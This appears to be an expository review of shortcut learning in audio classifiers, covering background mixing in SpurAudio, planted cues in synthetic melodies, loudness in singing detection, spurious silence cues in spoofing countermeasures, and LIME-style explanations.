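The pressure at a microphone is the sum of the pressures from every source, so a recording of a crow in the rain is *f*(*t*) + *b*(*t*), where *f* is the crow and *b* is the rain. The two often occupy the same frequencies at the same time. An editor therefore can't cut out the crow and paste it onto a different background, as they could in a photograph, where the bird hides whatever is behind it.

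A spectrogram doesn't separate them either. In a cell where the crow alone would have amplitude *F* and the rain alone would have amplitude *B*, the energy of the mixture is

*F*² + *B*² + 2*FB* cos *θ*,

where *θ* is how far the two waves are out of step. It varies from cell to cell, and nobody can read it off the finished recording, so there is no exact way to subtract the rain. Adding rain is exact, though. This is why researchers who want to control the background often start with separate recordings and mix them.

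The background matters most where the target sound is quiet. Suppose the rain is 8 decibels (dB) weaker than the crow in one cell of the spectrogram. If we ignore the cosine term, which tends to average out over many cells, the rain raises the energy in that cell by only about 0.6 dB. But if the crow calls for one second of a five-second clip, four fifths of the spectrogram's columns show only rain.

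### What mixing can leave behind

Mixing can also add cues that neither recording contained:

- Level: two sounds together are usually louder than one.
- Clipping: digital audio has a maximum value, and a sum that exceeds it gets cut off flat, which adds harsh overtones. Turning the whole mixture down avoids this but makes the target quieter.
- Abrupt edges: a background that starts or stops suddenly produces a click, which spreads energy across many frequencies.
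- Padding: filling a short clip with zeros creates a silence that no microphone would record.
- Repetition: looping a short background produces a regular pattern, and using one rain recording in many mixtures lets a network learn to recognise that recording instead of rain in general.

Background sounds and traces of mixing become spurious cues only if they are more common in one class than another. If someone added rain only to the crow clips, a network could separate them from the other clips by detecting that they had been mixed. Putting every clip through the same steps prevents the simplest version of this problem.

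### How SpurAudio controls the background

*SpurAudio*, released in May 2026, builds its clips from five public datasets. ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K contain environmental and city sounds, VocalSound contains human sounds such as coughs, and WildDESED and USM contain sound events in busier settings. Two annotators divided the sounds into foregrounds (the targets) and backgrounds, and assigned four kinds of background to each of 38 target classes. For example, pig sounds are paired with church bells, an idling engine, rain or a siren.

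Each mixture lasts five seconds and follows the formula

mixture = foreground + *α* · 10^((*L*_fg − *L*_bg − 8)/20) · background.

*L*_fg and *L*_bg are the loudness of the two recordings in LUFS, a decibel scale that approximates how loud a sound seems. The 8 puts the background 8 dB below the foreground, and *α* adjusts the background level further. With a foreground at −20 LUFS, a background at −14 and *α* = 1, the exponent is (−20 + 14 − 8)/20 = −0.7, so the gain is 10^−0.7, or about 0.2. This lowers the background by 14 dB, to −28 LUFS. The program then scales the peak of the mixture to prevent clipping.

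Annotators scored the mixtures from 1 to 5 on four questions: whether the two sounds were too similar, whether the background drowned out the foreground, whether the background was inaudible, and whether the clip contained any other sounds. They discarded mixtures with an average below 4, and 16,378 of the original 50,116 made it into the benchmark. This rule is lenient, because a clip with an obvious stray siren could score 1 on the last question and 5 on the rest, average exactly 4, and stay in. Annotators also can't filter out cues that people don't hear, like the rumble in GTZAN.

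### Matched and changed backgrounds

The benchmark tests few-shot classification, in which a program learns new classes from a few labelled examples. Each task has five classes, so guessing would get 20% right. The program gets one or five labelled clips per class and must sort ten unlabelled clips per class. The eight target classes used for testing, such as pig, crow and coughing, are not targets during training.

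In a matched task, the backgrounds in a class's labelled and unlabelled clips come from the same set. In a changed task, the backgrounds in the unlabelled clips may also accompany other classes. For instance, a vacuum cleaner might be heard behind coughs in the labelled clips but behind sneezes in the unlabelled ones.

With a four-layer network and five labelled clips per class, all 26 methods scored 1 to 13 percentage points lower when the backgrounds changed. A small loss doesn't always show robustness, since a program that guessed at random would lose nothing. The method that lost 1 point got only 48% right on matched tasks. DN4, which compares many small pieces of two clips instead of one summary of each, is a better example of robustness. With an 18-layer network, it lost 3.5 points from a score of 84.1%, while a standard method that averages over the whole clip lost 12.2 points from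 77.1%. One possible reason is that some of DN4's pieces contain mostly the target sound.

The losses were much smaller with one labelled clip per class, and three of the 26 methods did slightly better with changed backgrounds. *SpurAudio* suggests that extra examples reinforce the reliance on backgrounds. A simpler possibility is that the background is a more useful cue in the five-clip tasks, even if the program's tendency to rely on it stays the same. If each clip's background is a random choice from its class's four, a matched clip shares its kind of background with a single labelled clip 25% of the time, but with at least one of five labelled clips 76% of the time.

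### Does the background help, or does the change hurt?

Lower accuracy after a change of background could also be due to domain shift, so the researchers tested unlabelled clips that contained only the foreground. Accuracy was higher than with changed backgrounds but lower than with matched ones. Foreground-only clips should be easier to recognise, so this suggests that the model was using the matched backgrounds to classify some clips. But the labelled clips all had backgrounds, and that mismatch may also have lowered accuracy on the foreground-only clips.

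It would help to compare crow sounds mixed, at the same loudness, with a background from none of the five classes and with one from the recordings labelled as pigs. Both pairings would be unfamiliar, so domain shift would affect both, but only the background from the pig recordings would be a cue for a particular wrong answer, "pig".

A harder version of the benchmark comes close to this. Its eight test classes share five backgrounds (rain, car horns, sirens, street music and crying babies), so a background that accompanies one class's labelled clips also appears behind the others. Accuracy fell further, and *SpurAudio* concludes that the losses grow with the strength of the spurious correlation, not just with the amount of change. That is probably right, but this version also replaced backgrounds such as footsteps and wind with sirens and street music, which might simply make the targets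 harder to hear. The losses also grew when the researchers raised *α*, as expected under either explanation.

### Large pretrained encoders

Small networks might rely on backgrounds because they can't represent the target sounds well. To test this, the researchers froze several large pretrained encoders and put few-shot methods on top of them. The table gives the percent accuracy of two of these methods with five labelled clips per class. A prototypical network averages the features of each class's labelled clips and assigns a new clip to the nearest average. Proto-LP also starts from averages, but it classifies all the unlabelled clips together by spreading labels between clips with similar features.

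| Encoder | Prototypical, matched | Prototypical, changed | Proto-LP, matched | Proto-LP, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 71.9 | 61.2 | 56.6 | 54.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 50.8 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 36.6 |
| BEATs | 89.3 | 77.0 | 92.4 | 85.7 |
| AudioMAE | 93.1 | 80.0 | 97.5 | 95.1 |
| AST | 95.9 | 87.4 | 97.6 | 95.1 |
| CLAP | 95.3 | 87.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.7 | 85.0 | 98.2 | 96.7 |

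The better encoders raised accuracy a lot, but the prototypical network still lost 8 to 13 points. These encoders had an advantage because their pretraining data covered many of the benchmark's classes.

*SpurAudio* offers a geometric explanation. An encoder's features for one clip form a vector, with a length and a direction. In 15 versions of the small networks, adding a background shortened the vector but barely changed its direction. The cosine similarity to the average clean clip of the same class, which depends only on direction, fell by at most 0.025. A method that measures distance would treat the change in length as a difference between classes, whereas one that compares only directions should be robust to added backgrounds.

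This fits the four-layer network, where replacing an ordinary linear classifier with one based on cosine similarity reduced the loss from 12.7 to 6.0 points. But on each of the large encoders (AudioMAE, AST, CLAP and Qwen2-Audio), the cosine classifier lost slightly more than the ordinary one, for example 8.7 points compared with 8.5 on CLAP. Even a small turn may matter if it is towards the wrong class.

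Proto-LP's success therefore probably has more to do with using the unlabelled clips together. If the encoder places most crow clips near each other, the easy ones can help label a crow clip with a misleading background. This didn't work with wav2vec 2.0, a speech encoder that represents everyday sounds poorly. The method also requires a batch of unlabelled clips, and the benchmark's batches always contain ten from each class. Someone who wants to classify one new recording doesn't have such a batch.

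It is also debatable how much of this counts as a mistake. Given one clip of a cough with a vacuum cleaner in the background, a program with a frozen encoder has little except loudness to indicate which sound the label refers to. The losses with five labelled clips are easier to call mistakes, because the cough is in all of them while the background can vary.

### From mixtures to field recordings

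Mixing the same foreground sound with different backgrounds can show whether the background affects a model's answer. But how often sounds such as crows and rain occur together in real recordings can't be learned from artificial mixtures, so if a model's score drops by 10 points on the benchmark, it may not drop by the same amount in a forest.

The mixtures also differ from field recordings in ways that could matter. *SpurAudio* lists room effects, spatial cues and variation in recording equipment as missing. The 8 dB margin is based on measurements of everyday speech among older adults with hearing loss, and there is no particular reason it should hold for other sounds, such as a pig in the rain. Many of the foreground clips must also contain their own background, since they come from real streets and rooms. That background stays when the added one changes, so the benchmark could miss some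 shortcuts.

To check realism, the researchers used CLAP features to compare their clips with FSD50K, a large collection of real recordings. The class averages were close for crows (a cosine similarity of 0.92) and frogs (0.88), but not for laughter and sighs (about 0.56). This shows that some of the sounds are typical of their class, but it provides little evidence about whether the combinations are typical. Researchers can get realistic combinations by selecting recordings that already contain both sounds, such as the AudioSet clips of applause with laughter that Bolaños and colleagues used, but then they can't change one sound and keep the other.

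Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic acoustic identification of individuals in multiple species*, mixed field recordings to measure how background sound affects classifiers that recognise individual birds. A territorial bird usually sings in the same place, so a classifier could identify it by the sound of a nearby river. The researchers recorded little owls, chiffchaffs and tree pipits, and kept the stretches in which the bird was silent as samples of the background. They then mixed each test recording of one bird with background from another bird's recordings.

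Stowell and colleagues looked at changes in accuracy and in the classifier's outputs. The extra noise could lower accuracy just by masking the song. A shift in the outputs towards the bird whose territory supplied the background would be better evidence of a shortcut, because masking alone wouldn't explain it. With these techniques, they confirmed that recording conditions had confounded the results in set-ups like those of earlier studies. Those studies had often recorded each bird in a single session, so they couldn't separate the bird from its surroundings.

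Their remedy is to mix the training clips in the same way, combining every clip of each bird with background from each of the others. Each clip still contains its original background, so this doesn't remove the correlation entirely. But a clip of bird A with B's background and a clip of bird B with A's background contain sound from the same two places. The backgrounds narrow the choice to two birds, and the classifier can only choose between them using the song or a difference in loudness between the two backgrounds.

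Stowell and colleagues treat a mixed clip as equivalent to a recording of the same bird with a little more noise. This is reasonable for a small amount of noise, but animals can change their calls when their surroundings get louder. According to *Detection, communication, and individual identification with deep audio embeddings* (Tolkova, Klinck and colleagues, 2026), right whales call more loudly and at higher frequencies in noisy surroundings. A call recorded in quiet and then mixed with ship noise lacks those changes.

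### A shortcut planted in melodies

A fully synthetic dataset avoids leftover backgrounds but is less like real recordings. *Synthia's Melody* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that generates four-second melodies from random chords in a major or minor key. The classifier's task is to identify whether the key is major or minor. The planted shortcut is timbre, since the program can play the same melody with a smooth sine wave or a buzzing square wave. Timbre is audible in every note, while recognising the key requires combining several notes.

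The researchers trained networks on 40,000 melodies and varied the proportion that paired major keys with sine waves and minor keys with square waves. They tested each network on a matched set, a neutral set in which timbre was independent of key, and a set with the pairing reversed.

When the pairing was perfect in training, the network did well on the matched set, performed no better than chance on the neutral set, and got 0% right on the reversed set. Random guessing would get about half of the reversed set right, so a score of 0% means that the network consistently used timbre and ignored the key. This is much stronger evidence than the drops in *SpurAudio* that a network relied only on a shortcut.

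With weaker correlations, the network mostly learned the key. Its scores on the three sets began to differ clearly only when about 70% of the training melodies followed the pairing. So a network doesn't always rely on an easy cue, at least when many training examples contradict it.

Lin and colleagues also tried domain-adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to identify the timbre from the encoder's features, while the encoder is trained to prevent this and still predict the key. This kept accuracy on the neutral and reversed sets higher over a range of correlations, and also helped with two waveforms absent from the training data. It failed when the correlation was close to perfect, because any feature that predicts the key in the training data then also predicts the timbre, so the two training objectives conflict. The method also requires someone to identify and label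 the cue in advance.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a network only on sine waves, so timbre couldn't help it predict the key, and tested it on square waves. It labelled all of them minor. Its score would look like the chance-level result on the neutral set above, but the cause was domain shift rather than a shortcut.

### Loudness and singing

Lin and colleagues kept the loudness pattern of their melodies fixed and left its effects for later work. In real music, loudness can predict whether someone is singing. Moments with singing tend to be louder because producers of commercial songs usually mix the vocals to stand out. Schlüter and Lehner (2018), in *Zero-Mean Convolutions for Level-Invariant Singing Voice Detection*, chose a single loudness threshold using the training songs of Jamendo, a standard dataset for this task. The threshold correctly classified 68.7% of the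 moments in the test songs, compared with 53.7% for always giving the more common answer.

Loudness isn't part of the concept of singing, because turning down the volume doesn't make a singer stop singing. Lehner, Schlüter and Widmer (2018), in *Online, Loudness-invariant Vocal Detection in Mixed Music Signals*, showed that singing detectors respond to loudness anyway. They played one detector 30 seconds of white noise that grew steadily louder, and it labelled about half of the noise as singing. Changing the volume of instrumental music by 3 dB, a small difference to a listener, could also produce many more false detections. This happened for some recordings when the music got quieter and for others when it got louder, so the detector had not simply learned to label loud sounds as singing.

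Because the errors go in both directions, an average over many recordings can hide them. Lehner and colleagues tested each recording at seven volumes, from 9 dB quieter to 9 dB louder, and measured the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy for that recording. On one collection of pop songs, two detectors both scored 87.7% at the original volume. The median difference was 7.4 points for one and zero for the other, which used only features that don't depend on volume.

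Schlüter and Lehner then tried to make a neural network independent of volume. Randomly varying the volume of the training clips by up to 10 dB in either direction had almost no effect. The original network's error rate rose from 5.8% at normal volume to 7.6% at 9 dB below normal, and the network trained with random volumes was just as sensitive. The random changes may have been too small to break the link between loudness and singing.

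Changing the network itself worked better. In a logarithmic spectrogram, turning the volume up or down adds the same constant *c* to every cell. The network's first layer slides small filters over the spectrogram, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the cells *X* that it covers, with weights *W*. After a change of volume, the result is

Σ *W*(*X* + *c*) = Σ *WX* + *c* Σ *W*.

If the weights add up to zero, the last term disappears. For example, the weights −1, 2, −1 applied to the values 3, 5, 4 give 3, and still give 3 when all the values rise by 2. Schlüter and Lehner kept the sum at zero during training by subtracting the average weight from every weight in a filter. The error rate was then 5.5% at all seven volumes, so making the network independent of the overall volume did not reduce its accuracy. Other methods of doing this gave error rates of 6.2% to 6.6%.

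The remedy removes only the overall volume. If a song gets louder when the singer comes in, these filters can still detect the difference between neighbouring moments. A network could still use the producer's habit of making vocals stand out. Testing for that would require changing the volume of the voice separately from that of the accompaniment.

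## How can changing the audio show which cue a model uses?

Lehner and colleagues ran the same songs through a singing detector at seven volumes. This was an intervention, meaning that they changed one property of the audio and kept everything else the same. Any difference in the detector's output therefore had to come from the volume.

To test whether a model uses a suspected cue, a change to the audio must alter that cue without altering the correct label. *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging* (2014), which examines programs that attach tags to music, describes filtering recordings in ways that made no difference to whether anyone was singing. The scores for detecting singing varied widely, probably because the filters affected a confounder that nobody had identified. The same filters might not suit other tags. A filter that removed the bass, for example, could make the tag "heavy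 bass" wrong.

Researchers also have to decide whether to change the training data, the test data, or both. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues warn that making the same fixed change to both may leave the correlation between the cue and the label intact. If someone sped up every recording in a dance collection by 5%, the fast dances would still be faster than the slow ones, and a system could still use tempo to classify them. Changing only one of the two sets is usually better.

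### Planting a cue in one class

Another approach is to give a model a shortcut on purpose and see whether it takes it. In 2023, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues, in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, did this with the ASVspoof 2019 speech data. They used five kinds of processing, one at a time:

- MP3 compression, at random bit rates from 16 to 256 kilobits per second
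- White noise, between 0 and 30 decibels weaker than the speech
- Loudness adjustment, to a random level between −31 and −13 LUFS
- Non-speech zeroing, which replaces some of the non-speech segments with perfect digital silence
- μ-law encoding, a coarse way of storing a waveform that leaves small rounding errors

The researchers processed only the genuine recordings or only the fakes in the training data. In the test data, they processed either the same class, so that the planted cue marked the same class as in training, or the other class, so that it marked the opposite one. The table gives equal error rates, in percent, for a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), an older kind of statistical classifier. Without processing, its equal error rate was 7.92%.

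| Processing | Genuine in both | Fakes in both | Genuine in training, fakes in test | Fakes in training, genuine in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.99 | 97.85 |
| White noise | 0.00 | 0.01 | 99.98 | 99.99 |
| Loudness | 7.61 | 7.83 | 8.44 | 9.00 |
| Non-speech zeroing | 2.40 | 0.57 | 81.67 | 90.53 |
| μ-law | 0.41 | 0.38 | 78.79 | 82.02 |

When the cue was MP3 compression or noise, the detector was nearly perfect if the cue marked the same class as in training, and wrong about almost every recording if the cue was reversed. Loudness adjustment had little effect, possibly because the random levels covered such a wide range that the processed recordings had no particular loudness for the detector to learn. Shim and colleagues also tested two neural networks, but the published error rates for the two are identical in every row, probably because of a copying mistake.

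These experiments show what a detector can learn when someone adds a cue to its training data, but not that detectors trained on the original ASVspoof data use traces of MP3 compression. Those traces may not differ between the classes in the original data.

Two years later, in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues added a control for domain shift. They trained the GMM on unprocessed recordings and processed both classes of test recordings, which made the test recordings unfamiliar but gave the detector no cue to the label. Its error rate was 44.83% with MP3 compression and 52.55% with noise. Noise alone therefore reduced this detector to guessing, which gives an error rate of about 50% and so can't explain the error rates near 100%.

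They also trained on unprocessed recordings and then processed only one class of the test data. Zeroing the non-speech segments of the fakes lowered the GMM's error rate to 1.82%, while zeroing those of the genuine recordings raised it to 87.18%. The GMM treated blank non-speech as a sign of a fake, although nobody had added that cue to its training data. It may have learned this from the original recordings, but perfect silence can also produce extreme feature values, as filtering out the low frequencies may have done in GTZAN. This experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

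A neural network called AASIST, trained with artificial distortions from a method called RawBoost, had error rates of 1.56% and 1.82% in the same two tests. The planted μ-law cue also had little effect on it, with error rates of about 2% when the cue was reversed. But it was no more robust than the GMM to planted noise, with an error rate above 99%.

### From error rates to scores

An error rate doesn't tell us whether the processing made fakes look more genuine or made genuine speech look more fake. Shim and colleagues therefore modelled the detectors' scores directly, and Sahidullah and colleagues developed this into a broader method. For recording *i*, the model of the score *s* is

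*s*ᵢ = *μ* + *d* *y*ᵢ + *β*_gen Δ_gen,ᵢ + *β*_fake Δ_fake,ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ.

Here *y* is 1 for genuine speech and 0 for a fake, *μ* is a baseline score, and *d* is the difference in score between the classes before any effect of the planted cue. Δ_gen is 0 if the recording received the same treatment as the genuine training recordings and 1 if it didn't. Δ_fake is defined the same way for the fake training recordings. The *β* values measure how much these mismatches change the score, and *ε* is the remaining error.

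Suppose the researchers processed the same class in training and test. A genuine test recording then has Δ_gen = 0 and Δ_fake = 1, so its expected score is *μ* + *d* + *β*_fake. A fake has the opposite values, so its expected score is *μ* + *β*_gen. The gap between the two expected scores is *d* + *β*_fake − *β*_gen. In the published fits, *β*_fake = *β* and *β*_gen = −*β*, so the gap is *d* + 2*β*. Reversing the cue changes the gap to *d* − 2*β*.

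For the GMM and MP3 compression, *d* is 0.287 and *β* is 0.513. The gap is 1.313 when the cue keeps its meaning and −0.739 when it is reversed, so fakes then score higher than genuine speech on average. *β* is 0.533 for noise, 0.341 for non-speech zeroing, 0.173 for μ-law and 0.002 for loudness.

The ranking of the cues is plausible, but the model fits badly. If the scores in each class followed a normal distribution, a gap of 1.313 with the published residual variance of 0.781 would give an equal error rate of about 23%, but the measured rate was 0.00%. For μ-law, the formula gives a reversed gap of 0.203. This is still positive, which implies slightly fewer errors than guessing, but the detector was wrong about 80% of the time. The coefficients can show which cue matters more, but they are unsuitable for predicting performance.

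Researchers can use the same approach without changing any audio. Sahidullah and colleagues measured the proportion of non-speech and the signal-to-noise ratio in the original recordings. Each measurement alone separated real from fake speech, with equal error rates of 20.45% and 34.14% respectively, so the detectors could have used either as a cue. The researchers converted each measurement into a log-likelihood ratio, which is higher when the value is more typical of genuine speech. They then predicted the detectors' scores with a mixed-effects model, using the ratios as fixed effects and adding random effects that let the average score vary between speakers and between speech generators.

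Genuine recordings with a more typical amount of non-speech received higher scores, as expected from a detector that relies on this cue (the coefficient was 3.78 for the GMM and 3.89 for AASIST). Among fakes, the coefficients were −2.67 and −1.49, so both detectors rated fakes with a more genuine-looking amount of non-speech as more fake. A detector that only measured the amount of silence would have scored these fakes higher. Perhaps longer silences exposed more of the generator's unnatural background. The scores are clearly correlated with the amount of non-speech, but this analysis can't establish that one causes the other.

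Observation is sometimes the only option, because nobody can change a speaker's country of origin in a finished recording. Researchers can still choose which recordings to compare. Sahidullah and colleagues did this with speaker verification on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube:

| Same-speaker pairs | Different-speaker pairs | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same recording | Different gender and country | 0.11% |
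| Different recordings | Different gender and country | 0.69% |
| Different recordings | Same gender and country | 2.63% |

Taking both samples from one recording makes the task easier, probably in part because the samples share a room and a microphone. But a person's voice also varies from day to day, so some of the difference in difficulty may come from the voice itself.

### A causal graph of a fake recording

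Planted cues have a known origin. With an ordinary benchmark, researchers also need to decide whether a drop in performance comes from a shortcut or from domain shift. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) address this with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects.

The graph starts with the mechanism that produced the speech, either a human vocal tract or a speech generator. This mechanism determines the true label *S*. Three kinds of properties then shape the waveform:

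- *Z*, intrinsic traces: marks that the synthesis process itself leaves, such as irregularities in the phase of the sound waves.
- *C*_d, pipeline artefacts: side effects of how someone prepared the recordings, such as the length of the silences or the peak volume.
- *C*_i, channel effects: changes that don't depend on whether the speech is real, such as those from a telephone codec, which compresses speech for transmission.

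A detector converts the waveform into an internal representation, *Ẑ*, and uses it to give an answer. For an ideal detector, *Ẑ* depends on the recording only through the intrinsic traces, *Z*. Once we know *Z*, also knowing about the silences and the telephone line should not help us predict *Ẑ*.

Rubio and colleagues say that a detector has a shortcut when two conditions hold together:

1. *C*_d is associated with *S* in the training data.
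2. *Ẑ* still depends on *C*_d when *Z* is held constant.

Domain shift usually means that *C*_i has a different distribution in training and use. It can hurt a detector that meets neither condition.

Even when the cue is available (condition 1), condition 2 doesn't quite mean that the detector uses it, because a network can represent information that doesn't affect its answer. For example, all the WavLM layers that Elabid and Arar tested represented the length of the silence, but classifiers relied on it more at some layers than at others. Testing the detector's answers is therefore more informative than testing its representation alone.

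The graph also doesn't show which properties belong in *Z*. Rubio and colleagues treat unnatural silences as pipeline artefacts, although some may be real evidence of synthesis.

### Testing the two conditions

To test condition 1, the researchers measured eleven properties of each recording and compared their distributions in genuine and fake speech. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q* with average *A* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, it is

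JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*A*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*A*).

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of genuine recordings and 10% of fakes start with a long silence, and the rest start with a short one. The average of the two distributions is then 45% long and 55% short, and the divergence is about 0.40.

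Properties related to non-speech separated the classes strongly in both the training and evaluation data of ASVspoof 2019. They were less useful in the 2021 evaluation data and almost useless in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation data, where the organisers had trimmed the non-speech segments and equalised the volume. However, the ASVspoof 5 training data still contained these differences between the classes, and adding it to the 2019 training data made the cue stronger.

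For condition 2, Rubio and colleagues trained detectors that combine XLS-R, a large pretrained speech encoder, with a classifier network. The four main versions are named for their training method and data. They trained the "RB" versions with RawBoost distortions and the "DA" versions with a longer set of random changes, including trimming non-speech, adding echoes and background noise, simulating codecs and blanking out short stretches. Versions ending in "19" used ASVspoof 2019, and those ending in "24" used both ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5.

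The researchers then altered the test recordings. They added four seconds of digital silence or white noise at the start or end, removed bands of frequencies, added noise throughout, or changed the peak volume. They did this to the fakes alone and then to both classes. To measure the harm, they used a detection cost, a weighted total of accepted fakes and rejected genuine recordings, with the decision threshold fixed on unaltered audio. The relative increase is

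*δ* = (cost after the change − cost before) / cost before.

When they added silence at the start of the fakes, *δ* was 63.73 for RB-19, 15.60 for RB-24 and 0.49 for DA-19. They conclude that the RB detectors rely on non-speech, that more training data doesn't fix this, and that the DA detectors are "fully decoupled" from the shortcut.

### What the costs look like without the division

The value of 63.73 is so large partly because RB-19 made almost no mistakes to begin with. Multiplying each starting cost by 1 + *δ* gives the actual costs:

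| Detector | Unaltered | Silence before fakes | Silence after fakes | Silence before both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RB-19 | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| RB-24 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| DA-19 | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| DA-24 | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

After the silence was added to the fakes, RB-19 still had a slightly lower cost than DA-19. RB-24 did better with the added silence than either DA detector did on unaltered recordings. Its cost rose by about 0.09, close to DA-19's rise of 0.10. Another version of RB-19, with its encoder frozen during training, started at a cost of 0.109 and also ended at about 0.26, but its *δ* was only 1.43.

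RB-19's own increase, from 0.004 to 0.26, is still large. A shortcut is the obvious possible explanation, since genuine recordings in its training data start with more silence. But the increase could also come from losing most of the original recording. The detector's input is only 64,600 samples long, and the added silence takes 64,000 samples. If the software added the silence at the start and then cut each recording to length, less than 0.04 seconds of the original would remain. The paper doesn't state the order of these steps.

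Two other results suggest that missing speech isn't the main explanation. Silence at the *end* should leave the speech in place if the software keeps the beginning of each recording, yet RB-19's cost still rose to 0.18. When both classes started with silence, RB-19's cost was about 0.26 and DA-19's was 0.18. Because the costs are normalised, a detector that ignores the audio would usually have a cost of at least 1, so neither detector could easily have done so well with almost no speech.

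Domain shift is harder to rule out. Rubio and colleagues deliberately chose a silence much longer than those in the training data, four seconds, so the altered recordings were unfamiliar to the detector. Adding about three quarters of a second, the typical leading silence of a genuine recording in ASVspoof 2019, would be more informative because the detector would receive a familiar amount of silence paired with the wrong class.

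Adding silence to the genuine recordings as well hardly changed RB-19's cost, so nearly all the new errors were fakes that it accepted as genuine. This is some further evidence that RB-19 treats long silences as a sign of genuine speech. But strong white noise throughout the recordings also made it accept more fakes without making it reject more genuine speech, so it may tend to label unfamiliar audio as genuine, although the effect of the noise was only about a tenth as large as that of the silence.

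Comparing RB-19 with DA-19 doesn't isolate the shortcut either, because their training differed in many ways besides trimming. For example, DA-19 was trained on clips with blank stretches, which might have helped it handle silence even if it still used the cue. Elabid and Arar's comparison is better evidence for the shortcut because only the trimming differed.

DA-24 appears to depend on non-speech. Adding silence to fake clips lowered its cost, but adding silence to both real and fake clips doubled the cost, and adding white noise to the start of both raised it to about 0.91. The detector seems to have used the added segments as a sign of fake speech. Trimming and the other changes may have removed one dependence on non-speech and left or created another.

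More data also helped more than *δ* suggests. RB-24 still depended on the added silence, but its cost rose less than half as much as RB-19's.

### Codecs and domain shift

Rubio and colleagues use telephone codecs as an example of domain shift without a shortcut. The ASVspoof 2021 recordings had passed through several codecs. The worst, GSM, increased the cost of RB-19 by 81% and that of DA-19 by 68%. The researchers take this similarity as a sign of domain shift and contrast it with the results for added silence, where the two kinds of detector differed by a factor of about 100.

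However, the large difference for silence comes from the 2019 data, where RB-19's starting cost was almost zero. On the 2021 data, its starting cost was 0.302, and adding silence before the fakes gave a *δ* of 0.57 for RB-19 and 0.29 for DA-19. This difference is only about twofold, though still larger than the one for GSM.

The same problem affects the comparison between 2019 and 2021. Rubio and colleagues report that RB-19's *δ* for white noise before the fakes fell from above 60 to 0.67, and link this to the removal of silence from genuine recordings in the 2021 data. The absolute increase in cost fell only from about 0.26 to 0.20.

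Uniform harm across detectors also doesn't reliably distinguish domain shift from the loss of a shortcut. Domain shift depends on what each detector was trained on, so it may affect some more than others. Codecs should be less unfamiliar to the DA detectors, for example, because they were trained with simulations of the codecs in ASVspoof 2021. And if every detector had learned the same shortcut, removing it would harm them all to a similar extent.

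### When a change does more than intended

The largest *δ* in these experiments, 71.43 for RB-24, came from removing everything below 2,000 Hz from both classes, and didn't involve silence. Rubio and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the loss of real evidence, because those frequencies contain much of the speech. But they interpret another large increase as a sign of a shortcut. The two interpretations differ because of their assumptions about where the evidence of synthesis is, and the size of the increase doesn't show whether those assumptions are correct.

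A change that leaves the speech untouched can still alter how a network represents it. Elabid and Arar found this when they added zeros to the ends of recordings before passing them to WavLM Base. One of the encoder's early layers adjusts its values using their average and spread across the whole recording, including the zeros, so the padding also changes the features of the speech. In 500 training recordings, the features at layer 4 differed from the originals by an average of 31%, or 44% when the researchers trimmed the recordings first. Making later layers ignore the zeros reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Other encoders may handle padding differently, so researchers need to check the model they are testing.

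If changing a cue doesn't affect a model's score, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores the cue. When hum and loudness both identify the class, a model can rely on loudness once the hum is removed, and its score may hardly change. Testing combinations of cues can reveal this, but the number of tests grows quickly. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues create a separate test set for every combination, which means 4 sets for two cues and 1,024 for ten. Sahidullah and colleagues changed only one property at a time, which they list as a limitation.

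They also relied on their knowledge of speech to choose the properties. An intervention can only test a cue that somebody has thought of, and listening to the recordings won't always reveal the right one. The rumble in GTZAN, for example, was inaudible.

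## How do explanation methods show what one decision rests on?

Explanation methods can help find cues worth testing. They produce a local explanation, which estimates how much each part of one clip contributed to the label a model gave it. If a classifier labels a clip "applause" and the explanation picks out the laughter, a listener learns of a possible shortcut they hadn't already thought of.

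### Switching parts on and off

Many of these methods follow the recipe of LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a popular tool for explaining classifiers of text and images. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon, in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*, adapted it to audio in 2017 under the name SoundLIME. The recipe has five steps:

1. Divide the clip into parts, such as short stretches of time.
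2. Make many copies of the clip and switch off a random selection of parts in each, for example by replacing them with silence.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output for the label in question.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts this output from the switches (1 for on, 0 for off).
5. Read off how much weight the simple model gives to each part.

"Model-agnostic" means that the recipe only needs the model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. In step 4, the simple model is usually a weighted sum, *g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …, where *z* lists the switches. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimise

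Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²,

where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output for a copy and *π*(*z*) makes copies that resemble the original count for more.

As an invented example, suppose that a clip contains clapping, laughter and cheering, and that we can switch each of them off separately. The classifier gives the eight possible copies these probabilities of "applause":

| Laughter | Cheering | Without clapping | With clapping |
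|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| On | Off | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Off | On | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| On | On | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If all eight copies count equally, the best weight for a part is the average output with the part on minus the average output with it off. For laughter, these averages are 0.90 and 0.50, so its weight is 0.40. Cheering also gets 0.40, and clapping gets 0, so the classifier labelled this clip "applause" without using the clapping.

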